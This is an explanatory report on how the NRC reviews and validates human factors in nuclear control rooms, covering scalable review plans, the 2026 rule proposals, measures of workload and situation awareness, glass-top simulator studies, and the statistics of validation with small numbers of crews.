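The NRC wrote NUREG-0711 for large water-cooled reactors. A smaller plant might have a simple panel in place of a control room, operators at another site, or cooling that works without pumps. If staff applied the standard review to such a plant, they could require more than its lower risk justifies and still overlook what is unusual about it. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) therefore describes how staff can design a separate review for each application. The guidance is for applications under Part 53, but staff may also use it when applicants with small or non-water-cooled designs seek exemptions under the older rules.

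Suppose a company wants one crew to run six small reactors, cooled without pumps, from a single room. The reviewer starts with *characterization*, which describes the plant's purpose, the roles of people and automation, staffing, normal and emergency operation, maintenance, and testing. It also covers the company's human factors work and any important human actions.

In *targeting*, the reviewer picks out features that matter to safety and are likely to cause human error. Telling six similar reactors apart would probably be a target, but starting a backup feedwater pump would not, because the plant has no such pump. In *screening*, the reviewer decides which human factors activities to examine for each target, and in *grading*, which standards and guidance to apply. Finally, the reviewer *assembles* these choices into a review plan.

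Screening carries the most obvious risk because it can remove a whole activity from the review. If the reviewer skips operating experience, the applicant may never have to explain how its design prevents a mistake that crews at other multi-unit plants have already made. Without validation, the review depends on predictions of what crews will do. If the reviewer looks only at validation, serious faults may not become apparent until the design is finished and expensive to change, as happened with the safety parameter displays of the 1980s. The NRC therefore tells its staff to balance activities that shape the design against those that test the result, and to consider the risk of omitting an activity.

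Part 53 also limits how much an applicant can omit, because the regulation itself requires a concept of operations, function analysis and allocation, the use of operating experience, and a staffing plan. Under the older rules, most of these appear only in guidance. Part 53 also calls for direct indication of whether safety equipment can perform its function, which addresses the problem of the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island.

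### How much review is enough?

On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed a much broader rewrite of its licensing rules. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the announcement that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" to speed up the safe deployment of reactors (NRC, 2026). The summary of major provisions in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* lists no human factors requirement. The estimated savings of $1.86 billion, before discounting, are for the whole package.

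Some of the changes could still affect control rooms. Applicants could depart from the NRC's General Design Criteria without an exemption, and one of those criteria covers the control room. They could also propose risk-based or performance-based alternatives to prescriptive requirements. For the pump, an applicant might offer to show that crews can restore the flow within twenty-five minutes, regardless of how the display is laid out. That would test what matters most, but only in the situations that the test's designers thought to include.

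Another change affects the rule on when an owner may alter a plant without asking the NRC first. Owners could use calculated risk to show that an alteration makes an accident or equipment failure no more than minimally more likely. For a new display, the calculation would depend on how often operators make mistakes with it, which is hard to estimate before they have used it.

Six months earlier, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body with more than 3,400 members, had set out its position in its *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026). It called for the NRC to keep current human factors rules and guidance "at a minimum". These include the requirements that followed Three Mile Island, the human factors chapter of the Standard Review Plan, and the rules on operator licenses, training and fitness for duty. But the society supported Part 53 and its use of risk assessment.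 It argued that clear guidance would speed up licensing, because companies designing small reactors may have little human factors expertise.

Both sides accept that the review should depend on the risk, so their positions are closer than their wording suggests. They differ on how much of the existing framework must remain as a minimum. The society's members earn their living from this kind of work. Its statement does not estimate how many accidents each rule prevents, and the NRC's savings estimate does not isolate the cost of human factors reviews, so neither settles the disagreement. The case for a lighter review is strongest when a plant's physics makes human error harmless, and weaker when it depends on a prediction that operators of a new design will rarely have to do anything difficult.

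A second proposal, in September 2026, is more directly relevant to the society's list. It would make the licensing of control room staff more flexible, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

Flexible reviews also require more judgment from the NRC's staff, and the agency is losing experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. POWER Magazine reports that Nieh wants the commission to consider a final version of the July rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

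## Measuring situation awareness and workload in simulators

A simulator's log records when an operator turned a switch, but not whether the operator understood the state of the plant or was struggling to keep up. Researchers therefore measure situation awareness and workload separately. They cannot observe either directly, so they infer both from evidence such as answers to questions, ratings and heart rate.

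### Testing what the crew knows

In the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulator without warning and blanks the displays. The crew then answers questions about the plant from memory, which may cover what a reading is, what it means, and what will happen next. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's own data and resumes the scenario. The score is the share of correct answers, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the crew.

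SAGAT was designed for pilots, and researchers at the Halden project in Norway adapted it to nuclear plants as the situation awareness control room inventory (SACRI). Operators seldom memorize exact values, so SACRI's questions are mainly about change: whether a reading has risen, fallen or stayed the same over the last few minutes, how it compares with normal, and where it is heading.

SACRI's scoring comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to notice a change from the mere readiness to report one. Suppose an operator answers twenty questions, and ten of the readings have really changed. The operator reports eight of those changes, a hit rate H of 0.8, and wrongly reports a change in two of the ten steady readings, a false-alarm rate F of 0.2. A standard sensitivity score, A′, combines the two rates. When H is at least as large as F, the formula is:

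A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

Here the numerator is 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96 and the denominator is 4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.56, so A′ is 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect answers give 1. An operator who reports changes almost everywhere, with nine hits and six false alarms, has a higher hit rate but scores only 0.77.

The score is also sensitive to single answers because there are so few questions. If the first operator had missed one more change, A′ would have dropped to about 0.83.

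A more serious problem is the choice of questions. The crew at Three Mile Island could read the high pressurizer level and the falling pressure but didn't realize that the reactor was losing water. They would have scored well on a test that covered only individual readings, so someone who knows the scenario has to write questions about what the readings mean together.

Self-ratings are easier to collect. After the run, operators rate how well they understood the situation, usually on several scales. But people who have misread a plant don't know it, so they may rate themselves highly. An expert observer can instead rate the crew's understanding from what they say and do, for example whether they notice a trend before the alarm sounds. This doesn't interrupt the scenario, but the observer may not be able to tell whether a quiet operator understands the situation.

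### Measuring how hard the work is

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988, is a widely used workload questionnaire. After a task, the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, the operator also looks at each of the fifteen pairs of scales and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5. The total score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15, the sum of the weights.

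The table below uses average ratings from *Human Performance Test Facility Volume 7* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), collected after one scenario on a conventional simulator with hard panels and on a touchscreen copy, or "glass top". The two sets of weights are invented. A high performance rating meant good performance in that study, so the table shows 100 minus the performance rating.

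| Scale | Hard panel | Glass top | Weights, operator A | Weights, operator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 34.7 | 32.0 | 5 | 2 |
| Physical demand | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 28.0 | 20.8 | 4 | 1 |
| Performance (reversed) | 36.8 | 55.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Effort | 29.6 | 49.6 | 1 | 4 |
| Frustration | 9.6 | 44.8 | 0 | 5 |

With operator B's weights, the glass top scores (2 × 32.0 + 0 × 11.2 + 1 × 20.8 + 3 × 55.2 + 4 × 49.6 + 5 × 44.8) / 15, or 44.9, and the hard panel scores 24.9, so the glass top looks far more demanding. With operator A's weights, the same ratings give 29.1 for the glass top and 28.3 for the hard panel, which is hardly any difference. Some researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which here gives 36 for the glass top and 25 for the hard panel. Dickerson and colleagues tested the six scales separately, so their results don't depend on the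 weights.

A questionnaire given after a simulator run can miss a short peak in workload, so experimenters can instead ask for quick ratings during the run. In the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, operators say a number from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) when prompted. Experimenters can also add a small extra task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slower responses suggest that the main job leaves less attention to spare. Researchers call this a secondary task, but it is artificial, unlike the screen navigation that the NRC calls by the same name.

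Physiological sensors can provide evidence of workload without requiring operators to answer questions. Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2*, used scalp electrodes to record brain waves, chest electrodes to record the heartbeat, ultrasound to measure the speed of blood flow to the brain, and near-infrared light to measure oxygen in the blood at the front of the brain. Because people differ widely at rest, the researchers recorded a five-minute baseline and calculated percentage changes from it. If blood flows at 72.41 centimeters a second at rest and 74.51 during a task, the change is 2.9 percent. Physiological changes do not necessarily reflect workload, because stress and walking around can also raise the heart rate.

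### The NRC's test facility

Much of the NRC's human factors guidance rests on research from aviation and defense. To collect human factors data specific to nuclear power, the agency bought a low-cost simulator in 2012 and set up its Human Performance Test Facility, working with the University of Central Florida.

The facility's experiments use three kinds of task. In *checking*, the operator looks once at an instrument or control to confirm its state. In *detection*, the operator watches a reading until it changes. In *response implementation*, the operator finds a control and moves it, for example to open a valve. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) reports that detection was always the hardest of the three and produced the highest workload, whatever the interface or the person's role.

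The experiment in Volume 2 tested 48 former operators in pairs, with a researcher playing the senior operator who read out the steps. Every pair dealt with a total loss of AC power. Fifteen pairs used a full-size simulator with analog panels, and nine used a wall of eight touchscreens showing pictures of such panels.

The table gives the main differences between the two simulators. The effect size is partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation that the simulator explains after excluding the variation due to the other factors in the analysis.

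| Measure | Higher on | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration (NASA-TLX) | Touchscreens | 0.14 |
| Requests to repeat an instruction | Touchscreens | 0.18 |
| Workload ratings during the run | Analog panels | 0.26 |
| Increase in theta brain waves | Analog panels | 0.10 |
| Increase in beta brain waves | Analog panels | 0.26 |

The average frustration rating was 35 on the touchscreens and 18 on the analog panels. The printed F statistic, 0.12, must be a misprint, since an effect of that size would give an F of about 7. Hughes and colleagues suggest that people used to analog controls may get frustrated with a touchscreen, and that the analog room demands more of operators because they have to search more panels.

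However, the two groups differed in more than the interface they used. Their simulators represented different plants, and the analog procedure had 69 steps, compared with 48 for the touchscreen procedure. The touchscreen group filled in the NASA-TLX after each type of task, but the analog group did so only once, at the end. Some of the difference in workload may therefore come from the longer procedure or the timing of the questions.

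### Hard panels and glass tops

Interest in glass-top simulators has grown because companies restarting closed plants may need to examine operators before they have an exact replica of their control room. Dickerson and colleagues more directly compared a hard-panel simulator with a glass-top simulator of the same control room. The glass top was built at 75 percent of full size and ran the same plant software. Six NRC instructors formed two crews of three, and one NRC examiner observed them as if they were taking a licensing exam.

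Each crew ran two scenarios of about 45 minutes. In one, a leaking steam generator tube ruptured and the reactor failed to trip. The other combined a failed level signal with a leaking relief valve and a small loss of coolant. Both crews used the hard panels first and repeated the scenarios on the glass top the next day.

On a ten-question usability survey scored from 0 to 100, the hard panels averaged 77 and the glass top 41. The average across all kinds of systems is 68. In both scenarios, frustration and effort were rated higher on the glass top, but mental demand was rated slightly lower.

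Dickerson and colleagues do not report effect sizes, but dividing their t statistics by the square root of the number of people gives a rough estimate of the average difference in units of its standard deviation. The estimates are about 1.5 for usability and, in the tube-rupture scenario, about 1.2 for effort and 3.2 for frustration. These are very large by the usual standards, but samples this small often exaggerate effects. Some operators skipped questions, so the tests for the second scenario use data from only three people.

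The significance tests were also lenient. They were one-sided, so they tested only for differences in the expected direction, and the report calls two results significant although their p-values were about 0.07, above the usual 0.05. With two-sided tests, only frustration would have been significant in both scenarios, and effort would not have been significant in either.

Repeating a scenario should make it easier, so the fixed order probably made any extra effort on the glass top harder to detect. But the instructors had more experience with the hard panels. Dickerson and colleagues argue that familiarity doesn't explain the usability result, because NASA researchers found that people tend to rate new systems as more usable. That finding comes from simulated space missions, whose participants may welcome new technology more than instructors with years of experience on the hard panels do.

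The glass top also had faults that had little to do with touchscreens. Its graphics froze several times while the simulated plant kept running, and two of the four steam generators had the same label. One virtual button stuck after the operator let go, so the water level in a steam generator went out of control and the plant tripped. The frustration scores therefore apply to this simulator, and a better-tested one might score much better. Glare was a more general problem. Operators shaded the screen with one hand to see the controls, even though the panels had an anti-glare coating.

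The examiner also had trouble with the glass top. In the tube-rupture scenario, her effort rating rose from 8 on the hard panels to 64 on the glass top, and her frustration rating rose from 4 to 64. She had to stand close to the operators, and reflections and the operators' bodies often kept her from seeing which control they were touching. These ratings come from one person's first attempt at observing a glass-top exam, but the cause is clear and would affect other examiners.

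A frozen display would also distort a test of situation awareness. An operator who correctly remembered what the screen showed would get the answer wrong, because the state of the simulated plant had changed since the display froze. Dickerson and colleagues warn that the simulator's log would look normal, so the examiner could mistake the fault for an operator error.

### Can students stand in for operators?

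Licensed crews are hard to get for studies, and plant simulators are heavily used for training. Hall and colleagues cite a 1992 survey in which plants used their training simulators for an average of 2,000 hours a year, or about 40 hours a week. Halden built a full-scope simulator for research in 1983, and American and European crews have taken part in studies there. The NRC lists its controlled experiments with licensed operators among its main sources of data, along with a database of training scenarios. But such studies are expensive, and real differences can go undetected when the sample is small. *Novices as models of expert operators* (Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains that the NRC used college students as a proxy for expert operators for these reasons.

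The students used simplified panels. The researchers had removed 43 percent of the instruments and controls and replaced technical abbreviations with simpler names, so that students would find the tasks about as difficult as operators found them on the full panels. A researcher told them which step to carry out, so nobody had to diagnose the accident.

Under these conditions, students and former operators showed similar patterns. *Human Performance Test Facility Volume 5* (Dickerson and Hughes Green, 2025) concludes that students can stand in for operators on tasks that depend on simple skills or following rules. The evidence supports using students to find out, say, whether a button is too small or a reading is hard to locate. It is of little help in estimating how long a crew would take to recognize a leak, since that depends on knowledge the students lack. It also doesn't show that students'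 error rates or times would match operators', because the researchers had adjusted the panels to bring the two groups closer.

Researchers have also used a simpler simulator, Rancor Microworld, developed at Idaho National Laboratory. Its reduced control interface can be learned without years of training. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, compared professional and student operators on it. Yang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance Analysis Depending on Operator Expertise (Student vs. Operator)*, added the more complex Compact Nuclear Simulator. Using both simulators, researchers can check whether the gap between students and professionals widens as the plant gets more complicated, which matters for applying results from Rancor to a real control room.

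The professionals in the NRC's own studies were not current plant crews either. The former operators in Volume 2 included people from the navy and from a different type of reactor, and the glass-top study used instructors. Both groups know far more than students but lack the recent practice of a crew that works together every week.

### When the measures disagree

The measures agreed fairly well on which task was hardest. In Volume 2, former operators gave detection the highest workload ratings overall. During detection, they also made about twice as many requests for repeated instructions as in the other tasks, and the oxygen level at the front of the brain rose more than when they operated controls.

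The brain-wave results are harder to reconcile with the conclusion that detection was the most demanding task. Hughes and colleagues treat increases in theta and beta waves as signs of workload, but both rose less during detection than during checking. They suggest that the smaller rise in beta waves may mean that attention was fading, which is possible because watching for a rare change is dull. But if a larger rise means a heavy load and a smaller one means fading attention, either result would have fit the conclusion.

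Workload measures conflicted more sharply in comparisons between interfaces. Dickerson and Hughes Green reanalyzed an earlier study of 152 student participants, some of whom had used a desktop with a mouse and two monitors and others a wall of touchscreens. Brain oxygen indicated more workload on the touchscreens, but the students' own ratings on the NASA-TLX and the variation in their heart rate indicated more on the desktop. Students also picked the correct control more often on the desktop, so brain oxygen matched performance better than their ratings did. Dickerson and Hughes Green think the ratings may reflect the zooming and scrolling that the desktop required. If so, the desktop was tedious to use, but the tedium didn't make the students less accurate.

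Dickerson and colleagues describe an older experiment by Ulrich, Boring and Lew that had a similar result. Operators preferred a touchscreen but performed worse with it than with a mouse or a trackpad. Asking people which interface they like, or which feels easier, is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how well they perform with it.

Analyses of data from the same sensor can even conflict. Hughes and colleagues found no difference in brain oxygen between the touchscreens and the analog panels. In their reanalysis of the former operators' data, Dickerson and Hughes Green report significantly higher oxygen on the touchscreens during detection. The 2026 report describes heart-rate variation as evidence of higher workload on touchscreens, although the 2025 report found the opposite for students. A reviewer who reads only the latest summary would get the wrong impression.

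Hughes and colleagues reply that nuclear work makes several kinds of demand, so no single measure can capture it and researchers should use many at once. This is a good reason to expect some disagreement between measures, but using many also makes chance findings more likely. One questionnaire in Volume 2 had fourteen scales, and the researchers tested each for an effect of the simulator, the operator's role and the combination of the two. About two of those 42 tests would come out significant by chance even if nothing differed, and six did. Some of those six differences are probably real, but the test results alone don't show which.

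### The cost of asking

Measuring can change what the crew does. Freezing the simulator breaks the operators' concentration and gives them time to think, and a question about a tank's level may prompt them to check that tank after the restart. Giving ratings during the run adds a little work. Questionnaires afterward don't disturb the scenario but rely on memory, and operators who know the plant tripped may remember the whole run as harder than it was.

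Sensors also restrict movement and take time to set up. In Volume 2, only one operator in each pair wore the blood-flow and oxygen sensors, because the wires would have kept the other from moving between the panels. The researchers therefore had no brain-oxygen data for the person whose job involved the most walking. Training and sensor fitting took about 90 minutes, longer than the hour-long scenario.

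Everyone in that experiment gave ratings and wore at least some sensors, so the experiment can't show whether the measuring affected performance. An experimenter could test this by running the same scenario with some crews without ratings or sensors and comparing how quickly each group completes the important actions.

### Why there is no pass mark

Morrow and Hughes Green write that control room validation should confirm that workload stays within acceptable limits. But the NASA-TLX has no accepted score above which a control room is unsafe, and SACRI has none below which a crew is unaware.

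A pass mark for workload would need evidence that errors become much more common above a certain score, which the NRC's studies don't provide. The analog simulator in Volume 2 couldn't record the operators' actions well enough to measure performance, so the researchers counted communication problems instead. In the glass-top study, they collected performance and eye-tracking data but left them for a later volume. Even with such data, the threshold might differ between a calm shift and an emergency. The pass mark would probably also need a lower limit, since a person with almost nothing to do may stop paying attention.

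The scales aren't fully standardized. Hughes and colleagues describe the NASA-TLX performance scale as running from good to poor, while Dickerson and colleagues treat a high score as good, so a score of 80 could mean opposite things in two reports from the same agency. Situation awareness scores depend on which questions the experimenter asks and when the simulator stops, so 0.85 in an easy scenario may reflect less understanding than 0.75 in a hard one.

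Usability surveys have published averages, but these only show how a system compares with others. A control room could score above 68, the average on the System Usability Scale, and still hide a critical reading. Comparing a new interface with the old one in the same scenarios avoids some of these problems, because the crew, the questions and the plant stay the same. This comparison can show that the new interface is no worse than the old one, but that is reassuring only if the old one was good enough.

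The scores are more useful for diagnosis. In the glass-top study, mental demand stayed about the same while effort and frustration rose, so the problem was probably operating the controls rather than understanding the plant. The researchers who shadowed each operator noted what went wrong, including the stuck button, the glare and repeated attempts to make a control respond. Dickerson and colleagues suggest replacing complicated gestures with simple taps and checking every control, label and display before an exam. A designer can act on that advice even if six people are too few to measure the difference in workload accurately.

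## Testing the whole control room with real crews

Scores for workload and situation awareness have no built-in pass mark, but someone still has to decide whether a finished control room is good enough to use. Much of the evidence comes from integrated system validation, in which crews test the complete design in a simulator. The applicant compares the crews' performance with criteria it wrote beforehand.

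The parts of a control room need to be tested together, because a crew can run out of time when it has to use an alarm, a screen and a procedure at once, even if each works well on its own. *Integrated System Validation*, a 1997 guide for the NRC by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, rejects the older practice of calling a system validated once its components have proved reliable. It also accepts that no test can show a design to be safe in every situation. A design can only survive attempts to make it fail, as the philosopher Karl Popper said of scientific theories, so a test that any design would pass provides no evidence of safety.

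O'Hara and colleagues therefore assume that the design is unacceptable until the applicant shows otherwise. If they assumed it was acceptable, a small or careless test would help the applicant, because it would seldom produce strong evidence of a fault.

### Choosing the scenarios

A plant can break down in far more ways than anyone can test, so the applicant has to test a sample of situations. The NRC wants the sample to include normal work such as startup and shutdown, failures of the screens and control electronics, accidents, and some events worse than the plant was designed for. The crews' tasks should include every important human action and everything that gave operators trouble at earlier plants. Some scenarios should also put the crews under strain, for example with a burst of alarms after a long quiet spell, or work on a night shift.

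Tests should include some problems that the crews' procedures don't fully cover. The NRC gives the example of a ruptured steam generator tube at a pressurized-water reactor whose radiation monitors have failed. Radioactivity on the steam side is the main sign of such a rupture. Without the monitors, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and level, which could have other causes. The operators can treat the symptoms by following procedures, but they may have to work out the cause from their knowledge of the plant.

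For the invented plant in the earlier example, a scenario might begin with the main feedwater pumps stopping. The backup pump then fails to start automatically, and its discharge valve is closed. The testers write down the plant's starting condition, what triggers each failure, how many people are on shift and when the run ends. They also script what colleagues outside the control room will say by phone, since someone in the pump room could otherwise tell the crew what is wrong.

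An applicant could make the test easier by choosing easier scenarios, without breaking any rule about the test's size. The NRC warns against relying too heavily on scenarios that crews are sure to handle, that are easy to run on the simulator, or that match the textbook accidents for which the procedures work best.

### How closely the simulator has to match

The NRC lists seven ways the simulator should match the plant. The table's last column gives examples of problems that a poor match could hide.

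| Feature | What should match | Possible hidden problem |
|---|---|---|
| Interface completeness | All displays, controls and procedures, even those the scenarios don't need | Operators lose time searching among similar pages |
| Physical fidelity | Appearance, layout and distances | A label is illegible from the operator's seat |
| Functional fidelity | How the controls and displays behave in every mode | Operators mistake one mode for another |
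| Environment | Lighting, noise, temperature and humidity | Fans drown out a spoken instruction |
| Data completeness | Information from all the plant's systems | Alarms from another system distract the crew |
| Data content | Values from an accurate model of the plant | Two readings seem to contradict each other |
| Data dynamics | Timing of readings and responses | Screens slow down when many values change |

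A partial copy of the interface is useful during design, but O'Hara and colleagues consider it unacceptable for validation. The applicant also has to check the simulator before the test. The glass-top simulator whose graphics froze in the NRC's experiment would have failed the check for data dynamics.

Even an exact copy of the control room can't reproduce the circumstances of an accident. Crews in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong, and nobody loses money if they shut the reactor down. O'Hara and colleagues point out that these differences affect how alert crews are and how readily they put safety ahead of production. Crews therefore probably notice faults faster in the test than they would at four in the morning after months of routine.

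### Who takes part

The NRC wants the operators in the test to be licensed operators rather than instructors or engineers. They should reflect the range of experience, age and qualifications among the people who will run the plant, and the applicant should test both the usual crew size and the smallest permitted. The applicant should not select crews for their good performance, or use anyone who belongs to the design organization or took part in earlier evaluations of the design.

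Participants first receive much the same training as other operators at the plant. They practice until their performance stops improving, so that the test doesn't measure unfamiliarity with the new screens. But the trainers are not allowed to rehearse the test scenarios with them.

The NRC says the test should be run by people who were never on the design team, though they may work for the same company as the designers. Designers tend to test a system against the same assumptions they used to build it. They may also give crews small hints without meaning to, or judge a hesitant performance kindly.

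Strict independence has a drawback, because the people who know a new system best are usually those who designed it. Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, argue that testers need help from such experts to write good scenarios. An outsider might not know, for instance, that a certain pair of sensor failures makes the new display show a plausible but wrong value.

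### Running the test

The order of the scenarios matters because crews learn from each run and eventually get tired. With three crews and three scenarios, testers can give one crew the order 1-2-3, another 2-3-1 and the last 3-1-2, so that each scenario appears once in each position. The NRC prefers this deliberate balancing to random assignment, which evens out differences only when there are many crews.

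Balance also prevents misleading comparisons. If the least experienced crews got all the hard scenarios and did badly, evaluators couldn't tell whether inexperience or difficulty was the cause. O'Hara and colleagues explain that if the most experienced crews got those scenarios and did well, the test might miss that newer operators can't handle them.

Every crew hears the same briefing, because a remark such as "be careful with the procedures today" would make operators check steps they'd normally trust. The testers also need rules for when to step in, since a simulator fault can cause confusion that has nothing to do with the design.

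Before the real test, the applicant runs a pilot with different participants to try out the scenarios, the measures and the recording equipment. If the pilot crew finds the closed valve in ten seconds because the simulator plays an odd sound, the applicant can fix the simulator before the real test.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

The applicant has to say in advance which measures are pass/fail and which are diagnostic. Pass/fail measures determine whether the design is acceptable, and diagnostic measures help explain the result. In the pump scenario, the time until water flows would be pass/fail, and the number of wrong pages the operator opens would be diagnostic. Two crews might restore the flow in twelve minutes, one by going straight to the right page and the other after opening four wrong ones. Both would pass, but the second run would reveal a weakness in the design.

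Each measure also needs a criterion, and the NRC recognizes four bases for setting it. A *requirement*, such as the twenty-five minutes that the invented plant can go without feedwater, comes from engineering analysis. A *benchmark* comes from one existing system that people already accept, usually the old control room. A *norm*, such as the average score of 68 on the usability survey, comes from many earlier systems. If none of these is available, the applicant can use *expert judgment*, such as experienced operators' ratings of how well the crew communicated.

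A requirement is the most convincing basis because it reflects what would happen to the plant, but it exists only for tasks with a known limit. Benchmarks and norms show only how the design compares with other systems. Expert ratings can cover almost anything, but Boring and Lau note that the quality of these ratings depends on the type of scenario and on personal attitudes, such as how cautious the expert is. They also note that the industry rarely examines how much experts differ.

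### From a discrepancy to a retest

Suppose eight crews run the pump scenario. Seven restore the flow in nine to fourteen minutes, and the eighth takes twenty-seven. The recordings show that that crew's operator saw the "pump running" light, turned to another alarm and didn't notice the closed valve.

The crew missed a pass/fail criterion, so the testers record a human engineering discrepancy, listing the display, task, criterion and plant systems involved. The team then checks whether other pages also show that a pump is running but not whether water is moving. It also considers the discrepancy together with others, because several small faults may be serious when they affect the same task.

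The NRC expects the applicant to correct any discrepancy that could reduce the safety margin below an acceptable level, and to resolve every failure on a pass/fail measure before the design is accepted. The applicant must correct discrepancies with a milder possible effect on safety or justify leaving them. Some departures from a guideline may be harmless in the finished design, but the applicant must document why.

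In this case, the designers might add an alarm for a pump that runs without flow. They have to make sure the alarm doesn't cause a new problem, such as sounding during every routine pump test. They would normally check the correction with the method used to find the fault, here another simulator run. The original crews now know about the valve, so the testers need new crews or a scenario that disguises the same problem.

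Even if every crew passes the retest, that may be weak evidence that the alarm helped. If the alarm made no difference and one crew in eight would still miss the valve, there would be about a 34 percent chance that eight new crews would all pass. Recordings that show operators hearing the alarm, looking at the valve and opening it would be better evidence.

### What a few crews can show

Suppose a fraction q of all crews would fail a certain scenario. The chance that n independent crews all pass is then (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

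q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table gives this bound for several numbers of crews. It also shows how likely a test is to expose a design flaw, meaning that at least one crew fails because of it.

| Number of crews | Upper bound on failure rate if all pass | Chance of exposing a flaw that defeats half of all crews | Chance of exposing a flaw that defeats one crew in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 10% |
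| 3 | 63% | 88% | 27% |
| 8 | 31% | 99.6% | 57% |
| 59 | 5% | almost 100% | 99.8% |

A test with eight crews will almost certainly expose a flaw that makes half of all crews fail, but even if all eight succeed, the true failure rate could still be nearly one in three. The invented plant's risk assessment assumed that crews fail to start the pump one time in a hundred. To support that figure at the same level of confidence, 299 crews would have to run the scenario without a failure, far more than any plant employs. The formula also assumes that the crews are a random sample, which Boring and Lau say is rarely strictly true.

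Repeating the test with the same crews doesn't solve the problem. If eight crews each pass four scenarios, the formula would give a bound of 9 percent from the thirty-two successes. But a crew that misunderstands a display in one scenario is likely to misunderstand it in the next, so the thirty-two runs are not independent. The 9 percent would also be an average over four different situations, and the failure rate in the hardest one could be much higher.

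Because counting successes proves so little, testers also rely on margins, on agreement between different measures and on variety in the scenarios.

#### Margins

Knowing that a crew finished with fourteen minutes to spare is more informative than knowing only that it passed. Suppose the eight crews' times average eleven minutes, with a standard deviation of two, and follow a bell curve. A tolerance limit, a standard statistical method, then gives 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of crews would finish within about twenty minutes, well inside the limit of twenty-five. With only three crews and the same average and spread, that figure rises to thirty-two minutes, so three crews would not be enough even with this large margin.

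The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that crews' times follow a bell curve. That is reasonable for crews that do the same job at different speeds, but a crew that misreads the situation may not do the job at all. The operators at Three Mile Island left the block valve open because they didn't know they needed to close it. Testers can learn little about how often another crew would make that kind of mistake from eight crews that all acted quickly.

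O'Hara and colleagues also warn against relying on averages, since crews may reach the same goal in different ways. They want every run to stay within the limits, with enough margin for the extra variation of real operation.

#### Agreement between measures

If a crew finishes on time, answers questions about the plant correctly and gets good ratings from observers, one faulty measure is unlikely to explain the result. The NRC asks the applicant to compare related measures and find out why any of them disagree. But comparing measures only reduces uncertainty about the crews in the test, however many measures are used. Two ratings by the same observer may also share the same mistake.

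#### Variety

Each new scenario can reveal another flaw in the design, and difficult ones are especially informative. If operators can find the right page while three other things are going wrong, they can probably find it when nothing else is. This reasoning is weaker for failures that interact in ways nobody expected. Twenty components that can each be working or broken have more than a million combinations, and Boring and Lau point out that no formal method can measure what share of the possible scenarios testers have covered. Simulators are also less reliable for extreme events like the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, because engineers know less about how a plant behaves during such events.

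Together, these arguments give good support to the claim that the design has no flaw that would trouble many crews in the kinds of situation tested. They can also support a claim about timing if the margin is wide and the crews understand what is happening. They can't establish that misdiagnosis is rare, so an applicant needs other evidence for that, such as task analysis and operating experience. O'Hara and colleagues treat validation as only one part of a complete safety evaluation.

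### Validating new turbine controls

*Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation* (Braarud, Svengren and colleagues, 2018) describes the final test of a digital replacement for one US plant's analog turbine control system, which opens and closes the valves that admit steam to the turbine. The original system had become unreliable, and spare parts were hard to get.

The turbine controls take up a fairly small part of the control room and are not a safety system, so the plant didn't have to carry out the full validation in NUREG-0711. It chose to follow a reduced version of the guide anyway. The testers also applied the guide's methods to keeping the plant running and protecting its equipment, two matters the guide doesn't explicitly address.

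The test used one crew of two supervisors and two reactor operators who had already completed the plant's training on the new system. They used a glass-top simulator to work through scenarios that focused on the parts of the job the upgrade affected. Observers rated how well the crew performed its tasks, understood the situation and worked together. The operators rated their own workload and awareness, and the testers interviewed them as a group.

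Two specialists from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology led the test. Neither had taken part in the earlier human factors work on the system. A seven-person team from the utility, Idaho National Laboratory and an independent consultancy supported them. The two specialists drafted the scenarios and measures, discussed them with the support team and made the final decisions. Braarud and colleagues acknowledge that the full independence described in the NRC's guide is hard to achieve.

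The compromise protected the test's design better than its scoring. Six of the seven support team members also served as expert observers. Three of them came from Idaho National Laboratory, which was working with the plant on the modernization. Favorable expectations could therefore have influenced the ratings, even if nobody intended it.

The crew achieved its main objectives with sufficient situation awareness. The new controls were clearly better for warming up the turbine before a start and for testing its valves. The test also revealed discrepancies, which the team ranked by their possible effects on safety, plant availability, operation and crew performance. None was in the most serious category, priority 1. Braarud and colleagues concluded that the project could continue if the plant dealt satisfactorily with the priority 2 discrepancies. Priority 3 discrepancies could wait for future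 modifications.

With one crew, the upper bound on the failure rate is 95 percent, so the crew's success is very little evidence of how often others would fail. The discrepancies are more useful. An operator who can't find a control reveals a problem with the screen, even if nobody knows how many others would have the same trouble. The criteria also left a lot to judgment, because they combined the performance scores with topics from the interviews and observations.

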